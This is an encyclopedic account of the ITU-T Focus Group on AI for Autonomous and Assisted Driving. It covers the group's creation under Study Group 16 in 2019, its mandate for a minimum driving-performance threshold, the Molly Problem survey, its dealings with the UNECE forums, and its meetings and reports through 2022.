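# The ITU-T Focus Group on AI for Autonomous and Assisted Driving (FG-AI4AD), 2019–2022

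## What an ITU-T focus group is, and how Study Group 16 created this one

FG-AI4AD, short for Focus Group on AI for Autonomous and Assisted Driving, was a temporary working group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies. Study Group 16, one of ITU's standing committees, created it on 17 October 2019 to prepare for international standards on how well artificial intelligence must drive. Its chair was Bryn Balcombe of the Autonomous Drivers Alliance (ADA), a British organisation. According to its homepage, *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD)*, the group closed on 29 September 2022 after passing three reports to Study Group 16. None of them is a standard, because focus groups cannot issue standards.

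### ITU, and the bodies that already governed driving

ITU has 193 member states and, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, over 900 member companies, universities and other organisations. ITU-T, the Telecommunication Standardization Sector, is the part of ITU that writes standards, which it calls Recommendations. They are voluntary unless adopted into law.

Study groups draft ITU-T's standards. Each is a standing committee with its own field, and there were eleven in September 2019. Study Group 16 (SG16) covered multimedia, but by then it was also working on AI in medicine and on the gateways that connect a car to outside networks. The Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) advises on ITU-T's priorities and working methods, and helps settle which study group does what. The secretariat is the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), whose director in 2019 was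 Chaesub Lee.

The rules of the road came from a different UN body, the Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts two forums on the subject. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) deals with drivers and is responsible for the 1949 and 1968 conventions on road traffic, while WP.29 writes vehicle regulations. An AI that drives does not fit neatly into this division because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job.

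### What Recommendation A.7 allows

ITU-T's rules for focus groups are in Recommendation A.7. The edition in force in 2019, ITU's *Focus groups* (2016), merged the 2012 text with an amendment and made no other changes. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body, reproduced those rules in its *Proposed Modification to ITU-T A.7 Recommendation* (2020), along with the changes it wanted.

Any ITU member may propose a focus group by submitting a written paper, with draft terms of reference (the document that sets the group's purpose, tasks, parent group and lifetime), at least twelve days before the meeting that will consider it. There must be significant interest in the subject, and the study groups must either not be covering it already or be unable to take it on for now. At least four members, either states or companies and organisations from different states, should "normally" commit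 to supporting the work.

Either a study group or TSAG can then create the group. A study group may do so alone when the topic is within its mandate, if its chair first consults the chairs of any other study groups that the work might affect. If the topic falls under several mandates, or if this is unclear, TSAG decides, and can either act as the parent itself or appoint a study group. Study groups and TSAG both make this decision by consensus. A.7 also allows a faster procedure between meetings, but only for technical questions with no regulatory or policy implications. A minimum standard of driving would have been hard to describe in those terms, and SG16 used the ordinary procedure.

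A focus group differs most from its parent study group in who can take part. Study groups work through ITU's members, but anyone from an ITU member country who is willing to contribute may join a focus group. The exception is a focus group whose work bears on ITU-T's own strategy, structure or operations, which is open only to members. The chair must come from a member state or from a company or organisation with full membership of the sector, but a vice-chair can be a non-member. ITU's FAQ describes a focus group as an "arms-length" body, which can have its own procedures, meeting schedule, funding and types of output. A.7 gives 9 to 12 months as the typical time for a focus group to finish, though the parent can extend this. A focus group cannot change its own terms of reference.

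In exchange for this freedom, a focus group cannot issue Recommendations itself. Its participants approve a report by consensus and send it to the parent, which posts it among its meeting papers "for further consideration". For the report to become a Recommendation, a study group has to take it up as new work, redraft it in the proper form and put it through the members' approval procedure. In an appendix to A.7, ITU advises focus groups to write in the format of a Recommendation from the start, share drafts with the parent regularly, and have people who have written Recommendations before lead the work. It gives this advice because, as it admits in its summary of A.7, participants in many focus groups had no experience of writing technical specifications, and study groups commonly had to rework what they received.

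Some focus groups never aim to draft a standard, and A.7 accepts studies, roadmaps and analyses of gaps in existing standards as results. Under its 2016 text, a focus group could deliver everything it had promised without any of its work appearing in a standard. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity complained in 2020 that the rules left it unclear what would happen even to reports that were meant to lead to standards. It wanted parent groups to assign every report to a particular team, schedule a discussion of it and record a conclusion.

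### From Geneva to Budapest, May to September 2019

The idea for FG-AI4AD came out of the AI for Good Global Summit, a conference on using AI for the UN's development goals, held in Geneva on 28–31 May 2019. On the last morning, ITU's deputy secretary-general, Malcolm Johnson, opened the session on smart and safe mobility and cited the UN target of halving road deaths and injuries by 2020 (Johnson 2019, *AI for Good Summit*). In its press release on the new group, ITU traced the project to discussions ADA had led at the summit about the public's expectation that an AI driver should meet the same legal standards as a human one.

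ADA and ITU then planned a workshop together, and in September Balcombe spoke to two audiences in Budapest within two days, both alongside ITU Telecom World. The first was the Study Group Leadership Assembly of 9–10 September, where Lee had gathered more than fifty chairs, vice-chairs and other leaders from TSAG, the study groups and the existing focus groups. ITU's *Summary record of the Study Group Leadership Assembly, Budapest, 9-10 September 2019* (2019) reports Balcombe as saying that AI could help to reduce the 1.3 million road deaths each year, but only if the public trusted it, which required a minimum acceptable level of performance. He added that someone would have to monitor the AI continuously while the vehicle was in use, because corrupted data could make it fail mid-journey. An international platform, "e.g., an ITU-T Focus Group", could study these issues, he said, building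 on SG16's work on vehicle communications and ITU's long partnership with the UNECE forums.

The assembly agreed that such a platform was needed and encouraged SG16 to explore the idea with other study groups that had relevant work. It could do no more than that, because under A.7 a gathering of chairs cannot create a focus group. Noah Luo, who chaired SG16, moderated the session, and two other speakers described a close precedent. In July 2018 SG16 had set up a focus group on AI for health with the World Health Organization, the UN agency with natural authority in that field, to work out standard ways of benchmarking medical algorithms.

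The second audience was the joint workshop on 10 September, which ITU titled "The Turing Test for Autonomous Driving". The original Turing Test examines whether a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, and the organisers had in mind a similar test of driving. Lee opened the day by welcoming the industry's ambitions (*Here’s how we can build public trust in self-driving vehicles*). ITU's *Towards a ‘Turing Test’ for AI on our roads* gives the organisers' practical goal as a first version of a roadmap towards performance standards. According to ITU's programme, participants were to draft it in teams that afternoon, in a 90-minute session moderated by Balcombe. The programme also listed a speaker from Huawei, and AI for Good had announced another from the Telematics Industry Application Alliance, a Chinese body. Huawei and the Alliance both signed the founding proposal two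 weeks later.

### The proposal of 24 September

ITU (2019) posted that proposal on 24 September, as contribution 497 to the SG16 meeting due to open in Geneva on 7 October. It met the twelve-day deadline with a day to spare. The eight signatories were:

- ADA Innovation Lab Limited (United Kingdom)
- Bournemouth University (United Kingdom)
- China Telecommunications Corporation (China)
- Huawei Technologies (China)
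- Keio University (Japan)
- Telematics Industry Application Alliance (China)
- XPRIZE Foundation (United States)
- Ygomi LLC (United States)

No government or carmaker signed. The eight signatories came from exactly four countries, which roughly matches A.7's call for four committed members. The match is not exact because Japan's only signatory was a university, and ITU treats academic members separately from the "Sector Members" that the rule mentions. However, the rule is qualified by "normally", and other members could offer support once the meeting began.

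On the same day, ADA Innovation Lab joined six Chinese bodies, including Huawei and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, in a second paper, *Proposal to launch autonomous driving related technical study in SG16* (2019). It proposed studies inside SG16 itself, where members could work directly towards Recommendations.

### TSAG's two decisions that week

The proposal was posted on the second day of TSAG's meeting in Geneva, which had two other proposed focus groups on its agenda. ITU's *Report of the fourth TSAG meeting (Geneva, 23-27 September 2019)* (2019) shows that those two proposals had different outcomes.

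The first was a group on quantum information technology for networks, which China proposed on behalf of nine Chinese organisations and one Korean one. It was their second attempt. Delegates disagreed about whether a focus group was the right form and how broad its scope should be, so TSAG referred the question to an ad hoc group. After three sessions, the ad hoc group reported a consensus and revised terms of reference, and TSAG created the focus group and became its parent group.

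The other proposal was for a group on AI and "data commons", meaning pools of data that many parties share. Its sponsors were the XPRIZE Foundation, the Quebec AI institute MILA, the Korean university KAIST and ADA Innovation Lab, so two of the four also signed the driving proposal. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Mexico were in favour. The opponents had several complaints:

- **Scope.** The United States called the objectives too generic and later described the scope as "unbounded". The United Kingdom and Australia also found it too broad, and Canada feared that a group with so wide a remit would accomplish little.
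- **ITU's field.** The United States could not see what the plan had to do with telecommunications, and Germany doubted that it was ITU-T's business. France objected that ITU's member states had failed to agree on AI at their 2018 conference. Canada pointed out that no ITU-T study group was working on the topic.
- **Overlap.** The United Kingdom listed a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, the European institute ETSI and three existing ITU-T focus groups as already active in the area. The European Commission saw overlap with ETSI and with the engineers' association IEEE.

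Lee disputed the last point, saying he could not check the claimed overlap with the ISO/IEC committee without access to its documents. He said most of those he had been able to analyse were about big data and connected devices, with nothing on data commons. An ad hoc group met three times at this meeting too, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia still would not support the plan. TSAG deferred it to the next meeting and recorded a "global initiative" as a possible way forward, though it considered such an initiative outside its mandate.

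Some of these complaints would also have applied to FG-AI4AD, since driving is not telecommunications and UNECE was already dealing with automated vehicles. But the driving proposal concerned one use of AI and went to a study group that had vehicle work under way, so Canada's objection to the data commons did not apply. A.7 also helped, because it sends a proposal up to TSAG for overlap with another ITU-T study group, but not for overlap with an outside body such as UNECE. ADA probably did not choose SG16 to avoid a hostile TSAG, because the Budapest assembly had pointed towards SG16 two weeks before TSAG took up the data commons.

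### SG16's decision and the announcements

SG16 met from 7 to 17 October. It too gave the proposal to an ad hoc group. ITU (2019) lists two versions of that group's report with revised terms of reference, posted on 10 and 16 October. Only holders of an ITU member account can read them, so there is no public record of what the ad hoc group changed or who asked for the changes. SG16 approved the terms of reference on 17 October and became the parent group. Under A.7, a study group can decide immediately only when the topic falls "without doubt" within its own area, so no objection that the topic belonged to another study group can have remained when SG16 gave its approval.

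SG16, rather than TSAG, therefore created FG-AI4AD. Participants in an ITU forum on communication standards for transport heard on 28 October that SG16 had established the group, according to ITU's *Draft Report (CITS e-meeting, 28 October 2019)* (2019). Russell Shields of Ygomi, one of the eight signatories, chaired the meeting. On 1 November, ITU (2019) invited the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, to take part. The press release followed on 6 November, the same day The Robot Report published *ITU to devise ‘driving test’ for autonomous vehicles* (2019).

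ITU (2019) formally notified its members in TSB Circular 209, dated 21 November. It named Balcombe as chairman, reproduced the terms of reference and called a first meeting in London for 21–22 January 2020. It did not post the circular until 28 November, one day before the deadline it had suggested for visa letters.

TSAG's only recorded role was to receive information. The papers for its September meeting included the summary of the Budapest assembly, which contained Balcombe's idea, but its report of that meeting doesn't mention the driving group. In February 2020, a secretariat paper for TSAG on AI work across ITU-T described FG-AI4AD as "created under ITU-T SG16" (ITU, 2020) and was marked "for information". TSAG could have offered an opinion, as it did in September 2019 when it advised Study Group 5 to find a more focused title for a new group on AI and environmental efficiency. Study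 Group 5 had also created its group without needing TSAG's approval.

In CEPT's *Proposed modification of Recommendation ITU-T A.7* (2021), European governments complained that they could hardly keep track of new focus groups when any study group could start one, and asked that only TSAG be able to do so. ITU did not adopt the change, and the edition of A.7 it published three years later (ITU, 2024) still has a clause on study groups establishing focus groups.

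## The mandate: a minimum standard of driving for AI

The terms of reference that SG16 approved in October 2019 gave the group one main aim: to work towards international agreement on a "universal minimal performance threshold" for AI that drives or helps to drive. ITU wrote that the threshold should meet three expectations, which it attributed to the public:

- AI must never drive in a careless, dangerous or reckless way.
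- It must stay "aware, willing and able to avoid collisions at all times".
- It must drive at least as well as a "competent & careful" human.

ITU cited no survey for these expectations, and none of them contains a number. They also overlap, since careless driving ordinarily means driving that a careful person avoids, and a ban on it therefore adds little to the comparison with a careful human. But the demand that AI always be able to avoid collisions has no human benchmark and, read literally, allows no failures.

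### Vehicle, driver and the road traffic conventions

ITU wrote that meeting the threshold would require both "vehicle performance" and "driver performance". Vehicle performance, which is WP.29's field, covers the car itself, the electronic controls through which software steers and brakes, and the equipment for sensing, computing and communication. Driver performance covers skill, behaviour and licensing, which had until then concerned only humans and fallen under WP.1.

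Both forums had already done some preparatory work. In November 2018 GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated and connected vehicles, published a proposal to certify automated driving systems partly through real-world test drives and driving licence tests, with an experienced driver as the benchmark. A WP.1 resolution of October 2018 recommended that automated vehicles try to tolerate other people's mistakes safely and react to unforeseen situations so as to minimise danger. ITU also cited the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which saw a need to shift focus from hardware to behaviour and from admission to continuous monitoring.

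The evaluation had to be consistent with the 1949 and 1968 conventions, whose rules of the road are written for drivers. The 1968 convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. In September 2020 WP.1 accepted an amendment to this requirement, Article 34bis. Under the amendment, a vehicle meets the requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with national law on its operation.

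In ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the group warned that the amendment would leave automated systems outside the rules for drivers. The convention defines a driver as a person, so a system would satisfy the requirement for a driver without becoming one. Each country would then write its own rules, and those with little bargaining power might give way to manufacturers. If that reading is right, the amendment removed much of the common standard the mandate relied on. The only international expectations of an AI's behaviour would come from technical regulations, which are WP.29's responsibility.

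### The objectives and tasks

The terms of reference list 13 objectives and 15 tasks, which fall into five kinds.

| Kind of work | Objectives | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison and public debate | 5: work with other bodies, support WP.1 and WP.29, encourage participation, engage the public and the press | 3: list and contact standards bodies, inform the public, hold workshops |
| Mapping what exists | 3: plan research, identify technologies, find gaps in standards and law | 3: collect existing standards and practice, draft a standards roadmap, survey the technology |
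| The standard and its terms | 3: identify the minimum expected of a driver, study what police, insurers and courts need, analyse the EU's ethics guidelines for AI | 3: specify the threshold and burden of proof, harmonise terminology, define words such as "careless" |
| Data | 2: find what blocks access, analyse privacy | 3: describe the data an evaluation needs, describe the data the AI could supply, write guidelines on privacy and proprietary data |
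| Putting the evaluation into use | None | 3: guidelines for private cars, fleets and emergency vehicles, the roles of those involved, a roadmap towards ending road deaths and serious injuries by 2050 |

*Path Planning FG-AI4AD's activities in the global standards, regulation & policy landscape* (Balcombe, 2020) divided the group's activities into three workstreams: outreach, technical specification and demonstration, and research-based guidance. The guidance workstream covered anything useful that fell outside the scope of an ITU-T Recommendation.

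ITU asked for a specification that "defines a minimum performance threshold" but didn't specify a measure. The threshold could be a crash rate, a pass mark in a driving test or a limit on specific conduct, such as how closely a car may pass a cyclist. Using human drivers as the benchmark doesn't settle the choice. In its 2021 report, the group asked whether an automated vehicle should be safer than people overall or in each situation, and whether to compare it with the best driver or the average one. The group also worried that judging a machine by human standards might excuse distraction or slow reactions while ignoring dangers specific to software, such as hacking.

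"Competent and careful" partly addresses that, since a drunk or distracted driver is neither. The organisers of COLUMBUSS, a Dutch driverless-bus project, defended the human benchmark in ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) against the industry's claim of being twice as safe. They argued that a standard based on existing tests of human competence would be easier to apply and for society to accept. The group's final reports left others to set the thresholds.

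The terms of reference also call for a definition of the burden of proof, meaning who must prove what, and with how much evidence. The 2021 report shows why this matters after a crash. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and would probably want the vehicle's data to do so. National law might let a judge shift the burden to the producer.

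Proving safety before a crash is hard for a different reason. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, warns that early automated fleets will cover far fewer miles than ordinary traffic, so their rates of risky events cannot be compared directly with those of human drivers without adjusting for exposure to risk. An excellent record could be very weak evidence of safety if the fleet keeps to quiet streets in dry weather.

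The group was to define "careless", "dangerous", "reckless", "aware", "willing", "able", "competent" and "careful" in terms that software could apply and people could still understand. Software can use only conditions it can compute, whereas a court can weigh all the circumstances afterwards. A fixed minimum gap, for example, is easy to program, but it may be needlessly large in slow traffic and too small on a fast road. For software, "willing" presumably means programmed to put avoiding a collision ahead of finishing the journey.

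Balcombe (2022), in *AGI Road Safety*, broke the judgement into three questions: whether the AI understood the situation, whether it understood the hazards, and whether it took the correct action to reduce them. He then checked the outcome against Article 7 of the 1968 convention, which forbids behaviour "likely to endanger or obstruct traffic". This approach would help an investigator, but someone still has to define "correct" and "likely".

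**In-service monitoring.** The terms call for assessing the AI's driving in use, through the vehicle's onboard systems. According to the group's data specification, published as ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), the purpose is to make sure that someone can detect, record and investigate a near miss and use it to improve safety later, rather than to prevent the near miss itself. The driving software might also respond to an alert, for example by beginning a cautious stop.

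Manufacturers may regard driving data as commercially sensitive, and the 2021 report predicted that some would resist sharing it. It cited aviation, where companies share incident data with identities removed.

Passers-by raise a harder problem because they have not agreed to be recorded. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Data Privacy* notes that the data can include personal information about passengers, other vehicles and any vulnerable road user within range of the sensors. For a child, consent would have to come from a guardian. The group thought that investigating a collision would probably be a lawful reason to process such data. That reason does not obviously cover continual recording of people who are not involved in a collision, but a system that detects near misses has to monitor them too.

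### The argument from trust

ITU's case for all this work, which Balcombe had sketched in Budapest, has four steps:

1. AI can greatly reduce road deaths only if its use is widespread.
2. Widespread use requires public trust.
3. Public trust requires a shared minimum standard.
4. The standard must concern behaviour, and someone must check it continually.

Automated cars can prevent many of the world's road deaths only if they are widely used and the AI drives better than the people it replaces. Widespread use may come slowly. Balcombe's 2022 slides quote Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving company Aurora, who predicted in 2019 that small deployments would begin within five years, followed by a phase-in lasting 30 to 50 years. Nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, where, according to Swissinfo's *On the road to regulating self-driving cars*, fully self-driving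 vehicles will cost too much for large-scale adoption by 2030. Balcombe replied that cheaper cars with assisted driving can collect much of the same data.

AI can also save lives without driving. Balcombe suggested using phones to detect and report crashes that injure pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. He estimated that 500,000 fewer people would die each year if severe injuries were as survivable in poorer countries as they are in rich ones. Luciana Iorio, who chaired WP.1, complained in AI for Good's *Self-driving cars* that too much attention was going to technology and too little to users and their traffic environments. The case for widespread use is therefore stronger for AI in general than for AI drivers.

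Surveys gave plenty of evidence that people were uneasy about self-driving vehicles. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reviewed earlier surveys, which typically found discomfort, and reported a new survey of 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries. In a later World Risk Poll reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, only 8.4% of people in Indonesia said they would feel safe with self-driving vehicles.

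Unease does not always prevent use, though. Waymo had opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public by late 2020, without any international threshold. People can also trust a car too much. AI for Good describes an American study that introduced the same assistance system to two groups under different names. One group was told what "AutonoDrive" could do, and the other was told the limits of "DriveAssist". The "AutonoDrive" group was more likely to believe wrongly that the system could detect and respond to hazards. ITU partly addressed this objection in its 2019 press release, which described the focus group's primary objective as validating that driving behaviour provides evidence to justify trust. However, one of the focus group's 15 tasks was to provide information about the evaluation to "increase global public acceptance", which assumes that the results will be reassuring.

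Article 34bis provides the best argument for a shared standard. If each country writes its own rules, a pedestrian may have to expect different behaviour from the same car on either side of a border. But a shared threshold would not guarantee trust. The group doubted that the public would accept AI only slightly better than an average driver, even if injuries fell, because automated driving might cause new kinds of collision that people find intolerable. Danit Gal, a UN technology adviser, asked what would happen if a system suited one audience and another objected to its decisions. Other measures could also build trust. According to the 2021 report, a British law of 2018 reassured people that they could claim compensation through insurance. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, which monitors AI's effects on society, told Swissinfo that separate national and international regulation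 was needed to hold providers accountable. A common threshold looks useful for trust, but ITU did not show that it was essential.

The step of checking behaviour continually seems the most secure. Other road users experience what a car does, whatever its components, and a software update can change how it drives after approval. But behaviour is hard to divide between vehicle and driver. A car may run a red light because its brakes failed or because its software misread the image. The 2021 report argued against treating the physical car and its software as separate products in liability law, since the victim would have to find out which was at fault. The same example is a reason to assess the behaviour of the whole car, which makes it hard to assign "driver performance" to one body and "vehicle performance" to another.

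### What "able to avoid collisions" would require

In an illustration with assumed figures, a child steps into the road 10 metres in front of a car that needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is the distance covered while reacting plus the braking distance, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. This is about 19 metres from 50 km/h and about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. The slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits the child at about 43 km/h if it brakes without swerving. Even with no reaction time, the faster car would need 12 metres to stop, so faster reactions alone could not prevent the collision.

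Read literally, the second expectation would not allow the car to travel at 50 km/h. To be able to stop within 10 metres, it could travel at no more than about 33 km/h, or about 21 km/h if the child might appear 5 metres away. AI that could avoid collisions "at all times" would therefore have to drive very slowly on a street lined with parked cars.

A competent and careful driver would slow down near a school or where children were playing. On an ordinary road with no such warning, the same driver might reasonably be driving at 50 km/h and hit the child. The literal demand is therefore stricter than both the comparison with a human driver and WP.1's recommendation to minimise danger, which the car could satisfy by braking as hard as possible.

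A weaker reading would require AI to avoid only those collisions that sensible anticipation and prompt action can prevent. WP.29 similarly wrote that automated vehicles should not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" injuries or deaths. Balcombe responded that those terms still needed agreed definitions that matched public expectations. On this reading, the two expectations differ much less, and the disagreement is mainly about how foreseeable the child was.

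### The Molly Problem

One of the group's objectives was to take public debate beyond the trolley problem, in which a vehicle must choose whom to hit. ADA and the Technical University of Munich devised the group's alternative, which ITU describes in *"The Molly Problem" at a glance*. A young girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. The problem is to decide what should happen next.

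ITU (2020) introduced the problem at a workshop on 16 September 2020 to help decide what data the group should require. The scenario deliberately lacked detail so that people would think about the many ways such a crash could happen. It also exposed a gap, because Article 31 of the 1968 convention requires a human driver to stop, keep the site safe, preserve traces and notify the police if someone is hurt, but an empty car can do none of this unless it detects that it has hit somebody. Balcombe told Swissinfo that no standards existed for detecting collisions with pedestrians.

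The group put the problem to the public in an online survey, which had received 300 responses by the time of an AI for Good panel on the subject. The 2022 report on practical demonstrators gives these results for 11–20 October 2020:

| Would you expect the software to… | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| be aware of the collision | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| stop at the site | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| indicate a hazard to other road users | 97% | 2% | 1% |
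| alert emergency services | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| recall the time of the collision | 99% | n/a | 1% |
| recall its location | 99% | n/a | 1% |
| recall when it identified the risk | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| recall whether it detected Molly | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| recall when it detected her | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| recall whether it detected her as human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| recall when it detected her as human | 90% | 7% | 3% |
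| recall whether it took mitigating action | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| recall when it took that action | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| recall what action it took | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| have similar recall of near misses | 88% | 5% | 7% |

Respondents were also asked whether they would expect software without this recall to be banned from driving. In the report, 72% said yes, 15% were unsure and 12% said no, while Balcombe's slides give 73% for yes. The slides also show that 98% expected the software to recall the car's speed at the point of collision, a question missing from the report.

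These majorities are large, but they come from a small group of people who chose to take part. "Expect" is also ambiguous, because it can mean predicting that software will stop or demanding that it should. The question about a ban is the clearest test of what people would insist on, and it drew the least agreement. The survey did not ask about cost, privacy or how safely the AI should drive before a crash. Its results support requirements for recording and for conduct after a collision, but it did not test the three expectations in the terms of reference.

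A separate academic survey, described in the 2021 report, did distinguish between what people thought automated vehicles would do and what they should do. Large majorities thought the vehicles both would and should stop, call the police and record the scene. Respondents' preference for cars with these abilities was stronger than their willingness to pay for them. The group took this as a sign that the market alone might not provide these abilities.

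### A driving permit for AI

Recall of this kind would also supply evidence for an International Driving Permit for AI. ITU suggested in a 2019 press release that the "Turing Test" for the road might become the basis for such a permit. The AI would have to keep earning it through its behaviour on the road, rather than by passing a single test.

Balcombe made the Turing comparison because drivers, human or AI, need a shared understanding to predict each other's behaviour and risks. That is a good reason to want AI to drive in a familiar way, but human-like driving is a poor definition of safety. A machine could pass the test by making human mistakes, and one that drove far better than people might fail it.

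ITU did not explain who would issue the permit or why it could be withdrawn. A later British proposal, TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, shows what enforcement might involve. A regulator for vehicles in use could act against the manufacturer or operator, and might seek criminal prosecution if either had misled it or withheld data. Penalties would fall on companies because punishing software would achieve little. An international permit would also need countries to recognise one another's decisions, but Article 34bis applies only in the country whose rules the system meets.

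### GRVA's answer in September 2020

The group needed the UNECE forums to accept its place between them. In a presentation submitted to GRVA and dated 15 September, ITU (2020) set out its understanding of how WP.1 and WP.29 divided their responsibilities. It used the Molly Problem to suggest that the recorders required in vehicles should collect more data.

GRVA's vice-chair responded that the definition of AI and the related safety issues needed clarifying first, and invited ITU to join VMAD, the working group on methods for validating automated driving. The secretary of FRAV, which was drafting functional requirements for automated vehicles, extended a similar invitation. Canada's representative warned against overlap and wanted a formal mechanism for ITU to take part in the two groups. GRVA then agreed to ask AC.2, the committee that coordinates WP.29's work, how WP.29 should treat AI.

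The reply was polite, but it gave ITU no separate area of work. VMAD and FRAV were already working on how to test automated driving and what to require of it, which is most of what a minimum threshold involves. The question of definition was also still open after the focus group ended. The terms of reference for WP.29's own informal group on AI were adopted only in June 2025, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2025). UNECE's *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) shows that in spring 2026 the group's members were still drafting terms, definitions and an account of what AI is.

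## Who led the group, who took part and how it worked

As A.7 allows, ITU opened the group to any willing individuals from member countries, whether or not they were ITU members, and did not charge them to take part. ITU's *Liaison statement* to the Internet Engineering Task Force described the group as open to "anyone".

Participants registered online before each meeting, submitted any papers about a week ahead, and could read the group's documents with a free ITU account. In practice, language and time zones limited who could take part. Discussions were in English only, and the 2021 sessions began at 13:00 in Geneva, which is evening in Beijing but 4 a.m. in California. ITU had started the September 2020 sessions at 17:00 Geneva time so that people in the Americas could join.

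Consensus on a report meant agreement among the participants. Because they could take part as individuals, their agreement did not commit any government or company. A carmaker that did not take part could not block a report and had no reason to feel bound by it.

### Bryn Balcombe and ADA

According to ITU's *Biographies* (2020) for the London workshop, Balcombe had worked in Formula One, where he designed and patented vehicle-to-infrastructure communication systems and developed the business's first global media network. When he became chair, he was chief strategy officer of Roborace, a racing competition for human and AI drivers, and a director of ADA.

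ADA's company was one of the eight proposers. ADA also hosted the first meeting, and requests for visa letters went to Balcombe's own email address. ITU gave him four of the talks at the workshop the day before, including one on certification that he delivered on behalf of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Some of the mandate's wording may have come from the opening slides, *ITU Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI) for Autonomous and Assisted Driving*, in which Balcombe (2020) presented "aware, willing and able" to avoid collisions as a universal assumption about all drivers. Balcombe also raised the idea of a "21st Century Convention on Road Traffic", and ITU put the potential for a new convention on the agenda of the closing session. That went further than the terms of reference, which tied the evaluation to the existing conventions.

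A focus group chair has little formal power. Balcombe could plan meetings with ITU's staff and lead the discussion, but reports needed consensus, and only SG16 could change or extend the group's mandate. The group also had to report its progress to SG16, in papers such as ITU's *FG-AI4AD progress report to SG16 (April-December 2021)* (2022).

Balcombe's influence came mostly from how much of the work he did. He moderated workshops, co-wrote the academic survey on conduct after a collision and edited the technical specification. ITU's homepage for the group lists a chair and secretariat staff but no vice-chairs, although A.7 allows them. The secretariat consisted of Stefano Polidori and Mythili Menon, with Carolina Lima as administrative assistant by 2022. His central role gave the group continuity but made it heavily dependent on him and his organisation.

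### The meetings

The group met in person only once. The dates in the table include the paired workshop or webinar, which took place on the first day or just before the meeting.

| Meeting | Dates | Place | Paired event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21–22 January 2020 | London | Workshop on explainable AI |
| 2 | 4–5 May 2020 | Online | None known |
| 3 | 16–17 September 2020 | Online | Workshop on safety data and the Molly Problem |
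| 4 | 2–3 December 2020 | Online | Workshop on safety data for the Asia-Pacific region |
| 5 | 2–3 March 2021 | Online | Webinar on British regulation |
| 6 | 2–3 June 2021 | Online | Webinar on AI policy, standards and metrics |
| 7 | 6–7 October 2021 | Online | Webinar on AI for road safety |
| 8 | 1–2 December 2021 | Online | None announced |
| 9 | 16–17 May 2022 | Online | Workshop on in-service monitoring |
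| 10 | 28–29 September 2022 | Online | None known |

ITU opened the series of meetings with a workshop in London on 21 January and held the first meeting the next day (ITU, 2020). It had planned to hold the third meeting in the United States but moved it online because of the pandemic (ITU, 2020). It announced the fourth as fully virtual from the start (ITU, 2020).

The group's last meeting was probably its tenth. ITU does not number it, but ITU (2022) called the May meeting the ninth, and the group may have held another in between. ITU states that the group approved the specification at the last meeting, held online on 28–29 September 2022, and gives the same dates for the report on practical demonstrators.

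These meetings were short, and ITU scheduled 15 hours of them for 2021, not counting webinars. Most of the writing must have happened outside them, and ITU's announcements refer to separate review meetings on the technical reports.

### Three work streams and their editors

The group kept all three work streams that Balcombe had proposed in London until the end. The outreach stream included the workshops, the webinars and the Molly survey. The technical stream covered the data specification and the practical demonstrators. The report on ethics and law fits best under the third stream, research-based guidance.

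The group settled the titles of its three planned reports at its third meeting. ITU's *Initial agreed work programme (deliverables) of FG-AI4AD* (2020) lists Nynke Vellinga of the University of Groningen as editor of the second report and Matthew O'Kelly of the firm Trustworthy AI as editor of the third. The specification, on which the other work depended, had no editor yet. Balcombe eventually edited it, and Jorrit Kuipers of the Dutch firm robotTUNER replaced O'Kelly and finished the third report, on demonstrators. The programme also left the algorithms for judging the driving to a separate technical report, which is not among the three the group completed.

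Vellinga's report progressed faster than the other two in 2021. When ITU (2021) announced the March meeting, it listed the current draft of each report by number. ITU (2021) listed a newer draft of Vellinga's report for June, and ITU's *AI for Road Safety webinar and 7th virtual meeting* (2021) listed another for October. The other two drafts still had their March numbers when ITU (2021) announced the December meeting. Revisions may have been under way but not yet submitted, but for most of 2021 participants had no new official version of either report to comment on. Vellinga's report was also the first to be approved, at the December meeting.

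### Liaison with other bodies

The terms of reference asked the group to work with ITU groups on communication in vehicles, high-precision navigation, data security, vehicle gateways and machine learning in 5G networks. They also asked it to hold meetings alongside SG16's when possible.

Much of this contact was through liaison statements, the formal letters that standards groups send one another. In December 2020, for example, Study Group 20 sent the focus group a draft Recommendation on an architecture for network-based driving assistance, which is help that a vehicle receives over a communication network. ITU dates the focus group's reply to April 2021.

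In its last known statement (ITU, 2022), the group informed other bodies which reports it had approved. It sent the statement to SG16 for action. It also sent it for information to a radiocommunication study group in ITU, both UNECE forums, ETSI's committee on transport systems, SAE International (an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards), the British standards body BSI and IEEE working group P2846. A statement sent for information requires no action from the recipient, so this list shows whom the group wanted to reach but is little evidence of who used its work.

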